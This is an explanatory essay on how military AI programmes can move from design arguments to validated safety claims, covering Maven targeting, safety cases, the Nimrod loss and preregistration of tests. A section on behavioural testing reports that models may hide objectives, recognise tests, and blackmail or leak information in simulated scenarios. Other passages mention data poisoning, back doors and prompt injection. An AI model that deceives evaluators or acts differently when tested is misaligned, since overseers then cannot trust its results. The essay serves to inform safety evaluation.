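# Military AI safety research: the evidence needed to move from a design argument to a validated claim

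## What a design argument is and what a validated claim adds

Military AI safety research studies how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) without causing unintended harm. The systems range from software that sorts drone video to weapons that select their own targets, and the harms range from friendly fire to the bombing of a school. Some of this research proposes designs, such as a layer of automatic checks or a step where a human must approve an action. Other work measures how systems behave in use. The two support different conclusions, and people who run a research programme need to know what evidence would let them move from the first kind of conclusion to the second.

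### The basic terms

A *design argument* is reasoning from a system's structure to the conclusion that it should be safe, before tests have shown that it is. Suppose a program marks military vehicles in drone video. Its developers might argue that it will not lead to attacks on civilian cars, because an analyst has to confirm each mark before a commander sees it. They may be right, but that depends on how often analysts notice a wrong mark, which the system's design does not show.

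A *validated claim* is a statement about a fixed system version, under stated conditions, that has passed tests able to refute it. This means that a worse result was possible in the trial and would have counted against the claim. A validated claim for the same program might be that trained analysts using version 3.1 to watch daytime video of open desert confirm fewer than 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles as military. This is much narrower than the design argument, since it does not cover night, towns or version 3.2, but it gives outsiders a reason for belief that does not depend on the designers having foreseen everything.

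The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions, tasks and users to which a claim applies, which here means daylight, open desert and trained analysts. A *transition criterion* is the evidence, fixed in advance, that is required before anyone makes a stronger claim or allows a wider use. Before the program goes to units that work at night, for instance, it might have to meet the same error limit on night video that its developers have never seen. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Design arguments belong in a safety case but are not sufficient on their own. For the video program, it would also include the trial results, the analysts' training and the reasons for thinking that the trial resembled real work.

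Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its written specification, and *validation* checks whether it does the job its users need done, where they need it done. If the specification requires 90% accuracy on a library of sharp photographs, the program can pass verification and still fail validation because the drones send blurred video.

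Two kinds of testing supply most of the evidence. In *developmental testing*, developers and programme staff test a system while it is still changing, to find faults and check progress. For example, they run the program on each week's new footage and fix what it gets wrong. In *operational test and evaluation*, typical users try the system under realistic conditions, and people other than the developer run the test. An ordinary intelligence section might work a night shift with the program during an exercise while outside evaluators record the results.

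In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the decision to field a system, which usually falls to an authority outside the test organisation and also depends on operational need, cost and schedule. They worry most about a programme that has a clear claim and plenty of data but no sound argument that the test conditions match conditions in the field. Such a programme can satisfy every procedural requirement and still give little reason for confidence.

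### A design argument about who decides

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) is a clear example of a design argument. Wei and Shu start from the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which became public in early 2026, over the limits Anthropic set on military uses of its model Claude. They argue that a supplier with no command authority can still shape military decisions by building refusals into a model, changing the version, threatening to withdraw the service or keeping the records that would explain an output. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models, which version runs, where the limits lie, what the logs record and who approves the final action.

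The proposed remedy is a six-layer architecture. The first layer records where input data came from and how reliable it is. The second uses commercial or in-house models, which the design treats as replaceable, to produce summaries, warnings and options. The third, controlled by the state, routes tasks to the models, picks a fallback if one is unavailable and escalates doubtful cases. The fourth applies the state's own policy checks, and the fifth blocks any consequential action until a designated person or institution approves it. The sixth keeps the logs and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

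Engineers can verify some of what Wei and Shu want from this structure, such as whether any path through the software lets a model's output trigger a weapon directly. Other parts depend on facts that the structure does not determine. Wei and Shu argue that a mission can continue after a supplier withdraws, but this is true only if the replacement model is good enough at the task and staff who are used to one model can work with another. They also want people to be able to reject an output, trace its origin and interrupt the process, and they hold that human authority then becomes a property of the system instead of depending on the operator's caution under pressure. But an override protects people only if officers use it when the recommendation is wrong and time is short.

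Wei and Shu describe their paper as a conceptual and architectural argument, "not an empirical validation study", and they publish no benchmark data. They leave it to later work to develop tests of how well a system withstands the substitution of one model for another, whether the policy layer stays stable, and whether audit records stay complete across changes of vendor. They also call for evaluation with degraded communications, deception by an adversary and disrupted cloud services. The list of what to measure is sensible, but it does not yet include a threshold, a test condition or a result that would count as failure.

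Wei and Shu present only a public version of a proprietary approach, the Energetic Paradigm, and keep its internal methods secret. Outsiders who want to test the idea would therefore have to build their own version of the six layers, and their results would apply only to that version. Sovereignty and safety are also different goals. A state could keep complete control over its models, versions and approvals and still bomb the wrong building, so passing every test of decision sovereignty would leave most of the safety question open.

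### Targeting at scale in 2026

Design arguments now concern systems already in heavy use. In Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds on one map, marks possible targets and proposes weapons to strike them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House count of more than 13,000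 for the first 38 days. That count includes every target struck, however the military chose it, so it does not measure how many targets AI selected.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers review targets in parallel, so we can't tell from this figure how long any one of them had, but it does indicate how much the review step has to handle.

The public evidence on Maven is strongest on speed and labour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do with a team of 20 what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. There is less evidence on accuracy. The latest public figures, which the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks cites, date from 2024, and the software has changed a good deal since. Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in the corps's evaluations, and human analysts did so 84%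 of the time. These figures don't show how accurate analysts are when they check Maven's marks. Analysts using Maven could do better than either alone if the two make different mistakes, or worse than unaided analysts if people start to accept the marks without checking them. Finding out would require testing analysts and Maven together.

Design arguments have taken the place of the missing evidence. CSIS notes that the interface lets humans validate the labels that the AI assigns, and infers that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or judgement. CSIS is inferring a result in use from a feature of the interface. Cooper argues in the same way, giving an assurance that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot without saying how often they catch errors. Both statements may be correct, but neither is a validated claim.

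### What makes military validation hard

AI is hard to test in civilian use and harder in war, partly because an enemy adapts. An ordinary trial measures how often a system errs on the cases that testers sampled, but an opponent looks for the cases in which it errs and produces more of them. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, lists several methods of attack, including poisoned training data and hidden back doors. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and look up information as they go, can also be attacked through what they read. Richard and colleagues point to research in which a model treated text planted in a document as a command. A low error rate on passive test material is weak evidence that a system can withstand such attacks.

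Conditions in use differ from those in testing even without enemy interference, because armed forces must do most of their testing in peacetime, and often in one region. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe, and so may do badly in the tropics or East Asia. Repeated tuning can worsen the problem, because each adjustment fits the system more closely to the test region at the expense of places it had learnt to handle. Because the models are partly opaque, engineers may not find the problem by inspecting them.

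The system can also change. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent carries forward its earlier inferences along with the observations, and these alter its later behaviour. Its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test, and the old evidence goes out of date without anyone noticing. They reasoned from the properties of such agents and did not run experiments on fielded ones, so the concern is well founded but not yet an empirical finding.

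The failures that matter most may be too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose a system marks an occupied school as a barracks once in every 10,000 targets it proposes. A trial with 500 proposals would have about a 95% chance of containing no such error, while a campaign with 13,000 proposals would contain about one on average.

Secrecy limits who can check a claim, because classification hides test results and can even hide the fact that a system is in use. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reports that the US military fielded many AI targeting tools years before the public knew. Researchers who might have compared the record before and after did not know when the tools came into use. Classified programmes may also have already closed gaps that the public record suggests are open, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge.

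Militaries are also under pressure to field AI quickly. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks, and developers update such models every few months. A careful trial can therefore take longer than the version it assesses stays current. Delay can also do harm. GC REAIM thinks some tools could help commanders foresee civilian harm, and a tool that does so protects nobody until it is approved. One reason to settle transition criteria early is that a team that already knows what evidence it needs loses less time when a new version arrives.

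### Working, safe, lawful and wise

Public debate about military AI often conflates three questions: whether a system works, whether it is safe, and whether its use is lawful or wise. A 2019 strike in Syria shows that a system can work as a vehicle detector without being safe. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Shabibi recounts, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third. The survivor later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

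Safety depends on the whole chain from data to action. On the first day of Epic Fury, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. But a targeting program that used those maps could have matched the building to its record correctly and proposed the same strike, and a trial that scored only the match would have passed the program. Validation supports a safety claim only for the harms that testers measured, with the data and people they included.

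A count of deaths also doesn't settle whether AI made targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early military AI in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The increase does not prove that AI was the cause, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. But those who claim that AI made targeting safer still lack the evidence they need.

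Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Tests can inform both judgements, and GC REAIM holds that states have a duty to test the performance, reliability and legal compliance of their systems. But the people who plan or decide on an attack must weigh harm against advantage themselves, and the result depends on the facts of that attack, so an error rate that is acceptable over open sea could be unacceptable in a crowded town.

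A lawful use of military AI can still be a mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an armed AI system on a tense border that protects the soldiers there but might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. Testers could estimate how often it would make that mistake, but whether any rate is low enough to justify the risk of starting a war is a political judgement. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a similar question, whether the military should be free to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Better test scores would have answered only part of that question.

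## Turning a design argument into a claim that a test could refute

Wei and Shu's architecture and Admiral Cooper's assurance about Maven share the idea that a human keeps authority over the output. No trial could refute this idea as stated, because it leaves open which human, which output and how often the authority has to work. To make it testable, a research team can split the argument into parts, list its assumptions, look for reasons it might be wrong, and reword each claim so that a particular result would count against it. The example is again the program that marks military vehicles in drone video.

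### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims that support it underneath, and evidence such as test reports at the bottom. In *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE), a common notation, an "argument" joins each claim to the items below it and explains why those items justify the claim. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is similar but calls claims "goals" and arguments "strategies". Neither notation fixes a bad argument, but a diagram makes it easier to find the step that lacks support.

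In the example, the vague sentence about human authority goes at the top. Wei and Shu's conditions for human authority suggest how to divide it into four properties. For the video program, they would mean that:

- an analyst can reject a mark without disrupting the work;
- the analyst can see which version and which data produced the mark;
- doubtful or high-stakes marks go automatically to a more senior analyst;
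- no mark can lead to an attack by itself.

The evidence might be a software demonstration and a code review, and the reasoning is that an analyst has authority when all four properties hold. But all four could hold in a unit whose analysts confirm every mark they see. The tree therefore needs a fifth claim, that analysts reject incorrect marks, and neither the demonstration nor the code is evidence for it.

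### Assumptions and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build such trees. Under this approach, each step must be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true as well. This often takes an extra "side claim", for instance that the list of lower claims is complete. Here the side claim would be that authority requires only the four properties, and anyone who had to defend it would soon notice the missing fifth. If a team can't yet close a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" to the diagram as a reminder.

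The fifth claim assumes that analysts have enough time to look at each mark, and video sharp enough to tell a pickup from an army truck. It also assumes that they see the video itself, not just the program's label, and that rejecting a mark removes it from every other screen. Negating an assumption gives a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. For example, analysts might stop checking when marks arrive quickly.

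Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, perhaps because the trial used an older version of the program. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an exercise in which analysts confirmed a third of the program's wrong marks.

Under the method in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the team investigates each doubt and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a defeater. If further evidence refutes the defeater, the original claim stands. If the evidence confirms it, the team must change the system or the safety case or, if the flaw is small enough, openly accept it as a residual risk. Until the defeater is resolved, the claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree, count as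 unsupported. In the example, the team could test analysts at the highest rate of marks they are likely to face. If the analysts did stop checking, the team could cap the rate and write the cap into the claim.

Finding the defeaters is harder. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) notes that the search usually has no structure, and sorts real examples into seven broad categories that other teams can use as a starting point. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

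*Assurance 2.0* also includes a test of whether evidence is worth having. Evidence should be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For evidence e and claim c, one measure of its weight is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that analysts reject wrong marks, and the evidence is that their screen has a reject button. The button would be there whether or not they used it well, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is 0. If the evidence is instead a pass in a trial with planted errors, which good analysts would pass 80% of the time and inadequate ones 5% of the time, the weight is 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers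 in most cases, since a judgement of low, medium or high is usually enough. But the comparison explains why the presence of a design feature can be no evidence of how people will behave.

Asking the same question improves the wording of test results. "The system passed N tests" is true of almost any system that runs for long enough, if failures along the way don't count. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace it with a claim of N successes in a row and no other failures. A report that analysts rejected 190 wrong marks also means little without the number they missed.

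### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when nobody looks seriously for defeaters. The reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009) that the most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and a hot-air duct ignited it.

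BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team finished a safety case for the aircraft eighteen months before it was lost. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of fire at the duct, which the project team later rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

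Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A plane with fuel lines near a hot duct can fly for a long time before a leak and an ignition coincide, so the record was quite likely even if the design was dangerous. Much of the record also predated the permanent refuelling equipment that British Aerospace fitted in about 1989. A duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, was evidence against the design, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". A military buyer could make a similar mistake with a commercial AI model by treating years of office use as evidence about targeting.

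Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, H73 would have been an open defeater, and the claim that the Nimrod was safe would have stayed unsupported. But the rules also let a team accept a defeater as a small residual risk, and a team willing to call H73 tolerable could have done so. The rules require someone to make and record that decision, but they don't ensure that it is a good one.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when its top goal is that the equipment is safe. He preferred that safety case writers argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where they are not.

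### Writing the narrow claim

The US Defense Department has a framework for building such cases for AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts every programme from the top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In the preparation phase, developers document the system and its scope, define narrower claims, and decide what evidence they need and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. Once the system is in service, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

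Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave each programme to set its own limits on error and risk. Developers must decide what "defined scope", "intended outcomes" and "unacceptable risks" mean for their system, so a team could follow every step and still choose limits that are too lax. The table specifies six details for the claim that analysts reject wrong marks, and its numbers are only examples.

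| Element | Wording in the example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.1, with its present screen layout and training course | A new model or layout may change what analysts notice |
| Property | Analysts reject a mark on a civilian vehicle before a commander sees it | "Authority" could mean no more than having a button |
| Operating envelope | Daytime video of open desert, trained analysts, at most 30 marks an hour each | Analysts may miss more in towns or when they are busier |
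| Threshold | At least 95% of such marks | Without a number, any result could pass |
| Confidence level | 95% | A small trial can go well by luck |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the version, layout or training changes | Old evidence may not apply to the new system |

The claim is that trained analysts reject at least 95% of the marks that version 3.1 wrongly puts on civilian vehicles in daytime video of open desert, when each analyst reviews at most 30 marks an hour. The 95% confidence level means that if the analysts' true rejection rate were below 95%, the trial would pass them at most 5% of the time. The threshold and confidence level largely determine how many planted errors the trial needs. The team should record its numbers before the trial (preregistration), because otherwise it might lower the threshold to match a disappointing result, such as 91%.

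The other four claims need the same treatment but not always the same evidence. The claim that no mark can lead to an attack by itself concerns a property of the software, and its threshold is zero exceptions. Engineers can trace every path through the code and try to force a mark past the analyst. Their confidence depends on how thorough the analysis was, and the claim expires when the code changes.

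All five claims must hold for the top claim to hold, so doubt about each one adds to the doubt about the top claim. If a team is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies the five figures and gives about 77% for the top claim. They also point out that a team can gain confidence by claiming less. Someone who is 90% sure that a system meets a demanding safety level might be 99% sure that it meets the level below. Claiming the lower level is reasonable if that level is good enough for the intended use.

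### What tests of behaviour can support

Careful wording cannot make every claim testable. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests observing only what a model does can show that it has a capability, or put bounds on its bias or its robustness to specified inputs, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. The two probabilities in the formula above are therefore equal, and the evidence has no weight however many tests the team runs.

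Simple systems can have hidden properties too. Suppose an enemy has poisoned the training data so that the video program marks any car with a certain painted symbol as a tank. The program would pass every trial that did not include the symbol. Those trials would support a claim about how it classifies ordinary cars, but not the claim that it has no back door.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for claims that have too little support. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. On the public evidence, Cooper's assurance about human decisions is fragile in both ways, though it may still be true.

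The problem grows if a system can tell that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite simulated scenarios in which models from several developers turned to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their situation, and the models distinguished tests from real deployment. Good results from such a model show how it behaves when it detects a test, which weakens even a claim about bounded performance because the trial no longer samples ordinary behaviour. A program that only labels images probably has little ability to recognise a trial, but an AI agent that reads orders and files might recognise one from an invented unit name. Testers can mix unannounced test cases into ordinary work and compare the results with monitored use, which makes detection harder but doesn't rule it out.

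Evidence from inside the model could help. Seth and Sankarapu report experiments in which a simple classifier, applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But testers need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom have. Seth and Sankarapu also do not think these methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

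Tests of behaviour can still support narrow claims. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such tests are often adequate when a claim breaks down into specific, measurable parts, and their proposal uses claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where evaluators can decide X on data they control. The claim about analysts is similar, and because the testers plant the wrong marks themselves, the result also doesn't depend on the program behaving honestly during the trial. However, the planted errors may be too easy to spot. A deceptive model or an enemy might produce harder ones, so the trial should include the most convincing errors that a hostile team can devise.

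### When a narrow claim is true but useless

A claim with all six elements often covers too little to matter. A commander whose unit works at night in towns learns almost nothing from a result that covers only deserts in daytime. A broader claim without evidence would not help that commander either, and the narrow claim at least makes clear where the evidence stops. But people may forget those limits, or the team may have narrowed the claim until it no longer concerns the harm that worried them.

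A team can check a claim's limits by writing down the intended use before narrowing the claim, then comparing that use with the operating envelope. Suppose a unit expects 1,000 marks a month, of which 600 come from desert video by day, 300 from night video and 100 from towns. A claim limited to desert video by day covers 60% of the work. The team should also consider where the harm would fall, since the 100 marks in towns might involve most of the civilian cars. The team needs to repeat this comparison for each new deployment. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a British guide, contrasts the stable, well-understood context of commercial aviation with that of military flying, which varies greatly from one role to another.

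Analysts could reject 95% of the program's wrong marks by rejecting nearly every mark, which would make the program worthless. The team therefore needs a second claim, that analysts confirm most of the correct marks. It also needs to know how many wrong marks the program produces. Analysts who reject 95% of wrong marks would still let through about one a month if the program produced 20 a month on civilian vehicles, and about 20 if it produced 400.

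Finally, someone has to keep the program's use within the conditions the claim covers. Kapusta and colleagues include foreseeable misuse when they document a system's scope. If analysts are likely to keep using the program after dusk, the team needs either night trials or a control that switches the marks off then.

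## Setting the evidence and the decision rule before the tests

Even if a trial fails to support the claim that analysts reject at least 95% of wrong marks, the team can still make the claim look validated by choosing what to report after seeing the results. Suppose an exercise yields ten measures of performance, such as rejections by day, rejections late in a shift and time per mark. If the system is inadequate on all ten, each measure has a 5% chance of a false pass and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that picked its headline measure afterwards would have that same chance of reporting a pass. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers the figure, but it stays above 5% unless they all pass and fail together.

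Even an honest evaluator can bias the results. It may be right to drop a session because the analyst was ill, but an evaluator is more likely to look for such a reason when the score was bad. The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which the team deposits a dated record of its hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting the data. The team can then run a *confirmatory test*, which follows a fixed plan to decide whether a claim holds. A team looking for ideas or faults can run an *exploratory test*, which doesn't need a fixed plan.

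### What the plan has to fix

The plan opens with the narrow claim, including the version, conditions and threshold. For the video program, it would then settle:

- The metrics. The main one is the share of wrong marks on civilian vehicles that analysts reject. Analysts must also confirm at least 90% of correct marks.
- The test population. The plan says how the organisers choose the analysts and the video. Volunteers from the best unit would flatter the system.
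- The exclusions. A session might not count if the video feed fails for more than five minutes, but it counts if the analyst simply does badly.
- The stopping rule. The trial ends after a set number of planted errors. A team that checks the score daily and stops on a good day will get more false passes than it has allowed for.
- The analysis. The plan gives the formula and the treatment of missing answers, and preferably includes the code that will do the calculation.
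- The decision that follows from each possible result.

Teams most often leave out the last item. In the example, the trial could test analysts at rates of up to 15 marks an hour and of 16 to 30. Analysts pass at a given rate if the trial shows, with the planned confidence, that they meet both limits. They fail if it shows that they miss either one, and any other result is inconclusive.

| Result | Decision |
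|---|---|
| Pass at both rates | Advance: one unit may use the program for desert video by day, at up to 30 marks an hour |
| Pass at the slower rate only | Narrow: the same, but at up to 15 marks an hour |
| Inconclusive at the slower rate | Repeat once, with new video and more planted errors; a second inconclusive result counts as a failure |
| Fail at the slower rate | Stop: no more trials of this version |

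The team considers the faster rate only if analysts have passed at the slower one, so testing both rates doesn't raise the chance of a false pass. Repeating the trial does raise it, because an inadequate system gets a second try. The plan can allow for this by limiting the chance of a false pass to 2.5% in each of the two trials, which keeps the total within 5%.

The team may narrow the claim only in ways listed in the plan. If it notices after the tests that analysts did well with video from one type of camera, it can investigate that result in another trial, but it has not yet validated a claim about that camera.

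### A sealed deposit for classified work

A classified programme often can't post its plan on a public registry, as civilian researchers can, because an enemy might learn from the threshold how many errors to expect. It can instead give a sealed, dated copy to an outside party with the right clearances, such as a national audit office or another service's test organisation.

If the outside party can't hold the text, the team can deposit a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the hash alone. But an outsider who knew the standard form of such plans could guess the missing numbers and check each guess against the hash. To prevent this, the team should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. After the trial, a cleared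 reviewer recomputes the hash from the file and confirms that it matches the deposited one.

A matching hash proves only that the file existed on the deposit date. A team could deposit five plans with five thresholds and later reveal only the one that best suits its results, or run the trial before depositing anything. The custodian should therefore count the deposits and hold the *independent test dataset*, which is kept from the developers, until the team deposits its plan. At the end, the custodian can publish a short unclassified statement giving the deposit date, the number of plans and trials, any departures from the plan, and the decision.

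*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement.

### Evidence that advance commitment changes results

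Some of the best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All the later teams had declared their main outcome on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before they published, and none of the earlier teams had.

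The registered trials also suggest how this might have happened. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half could have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin do not conclude that registration caused the drop. They found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. The timing also complicates the case for registration, because 18 of the 25 registered trials in their table started before 2000, the year the registry opened. Many teams therefore probably registered trials already under way. Registration could have stopped teams from switching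 outcomes at the end of those trials, but it can't have shaped the original designs.

Psychologists have gone further with Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods and the journal accepts the study before the research begins (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers.

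The cause of this gap is unclear too. Authors choose the format, and they may choose it for ideas they already doubt. The format also makes two changes at once, because a fixed plan limits flexible analysis while advance acceptance gets failures published that would otherwise have gone unreported. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched standard papers, and noted that there was little evidence that the format reduced bias as intended. Some comparisons in psychology have found fewer positive results among studies preregistered without advance review, and others have found no difference.

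Committing to the evidence and decision rule before testing probably prevents some false successes, though nobody knows how many, and writing a plan costs little compared with running a trial. The benefit may depend as much on reporting every result as on the plan. Secrecy makes it easy for a military programme to shelve a failed trial, so the custodian should publish the number of trials.

### Plans and reports for AI tests

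Tests of AI models leave even more room for choice, because another attempt may take seconds and cost pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a simulation that tested language models for anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the opposite effect. A researcher could have reported only three models that agreed and called the finding robust.

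Vaccaro's template for a plan requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the limit on retries, and a rule for handling refusals. If a second model grades the answers, the plan must also specify that model's version and instructions. Researchers must disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A team can legitimately try fifteen prompts on an intelligence-summarising agent, but it may have found the one prompt that happens to suit the test. Vaccaro points out that publishing the code would not reveal the earlier attempts, because the code contains only the version the team kept.

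Preregistration seems more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result they like. Vaccaro makes this argument in reply to some economists who doubt that preregistering such experiments is worth the trouble. Preregistration still depends on researchers being honest about their pilot work, and keeping the test data with a custodian gives stronger protection.

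In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used such a plan to audit 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available. Their plan included "framing maps", which tied possible results to the wording they would use in the abstract. A military team could likewise write in advance the sentence that a commander will read after each possible outcome. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to extract their data with one AI model, but switched to a cheaper one and recorded the change in a list of deviations. They registered their plan before they posted the paper, but a confirmatory test needs its plan registered earlier, before the data are collected.

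Any reader of a test report could ask a question from STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues: what evidence would have falsified the conclusion, and did the evaluators preregister it? In an invented example, a developer gives five conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. The model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of them. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

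The standard covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could set a condition that no model would meet and still report it perfectly. To get full credit, a developer has to report whether it preregistered its interpretation, so admitting that it didn't might be enough.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results into a common record, and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the sources omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. The framework lists preregistration as something to document, but the cards leave commitments made before a test to separate registries, since published reports seldom contain them.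 Readers must therefore check a registry to find out whether the plan came before the data.

### Exams in military research

Military research had a version of this idea long before language models. George Heilmeier, who directed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a project. The proposer has to explain in plain language what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, and what the risks, cost and schedule are. The last question is what "mid-term and final exams" will check for success. DARPA still uses the questions, and its programmes commonly run in phases with target figures that teams must reach to continue.

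Under the public rules of DARPA's first Grand Challenge, in 2004, a driverless vehicle had to cross about 140 miles of desert within ten hours to win a million dollars. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. In 2005 it held a second race over a similar distance, rather than one easy enough for the first entrants to pass, and five vehicles finished.

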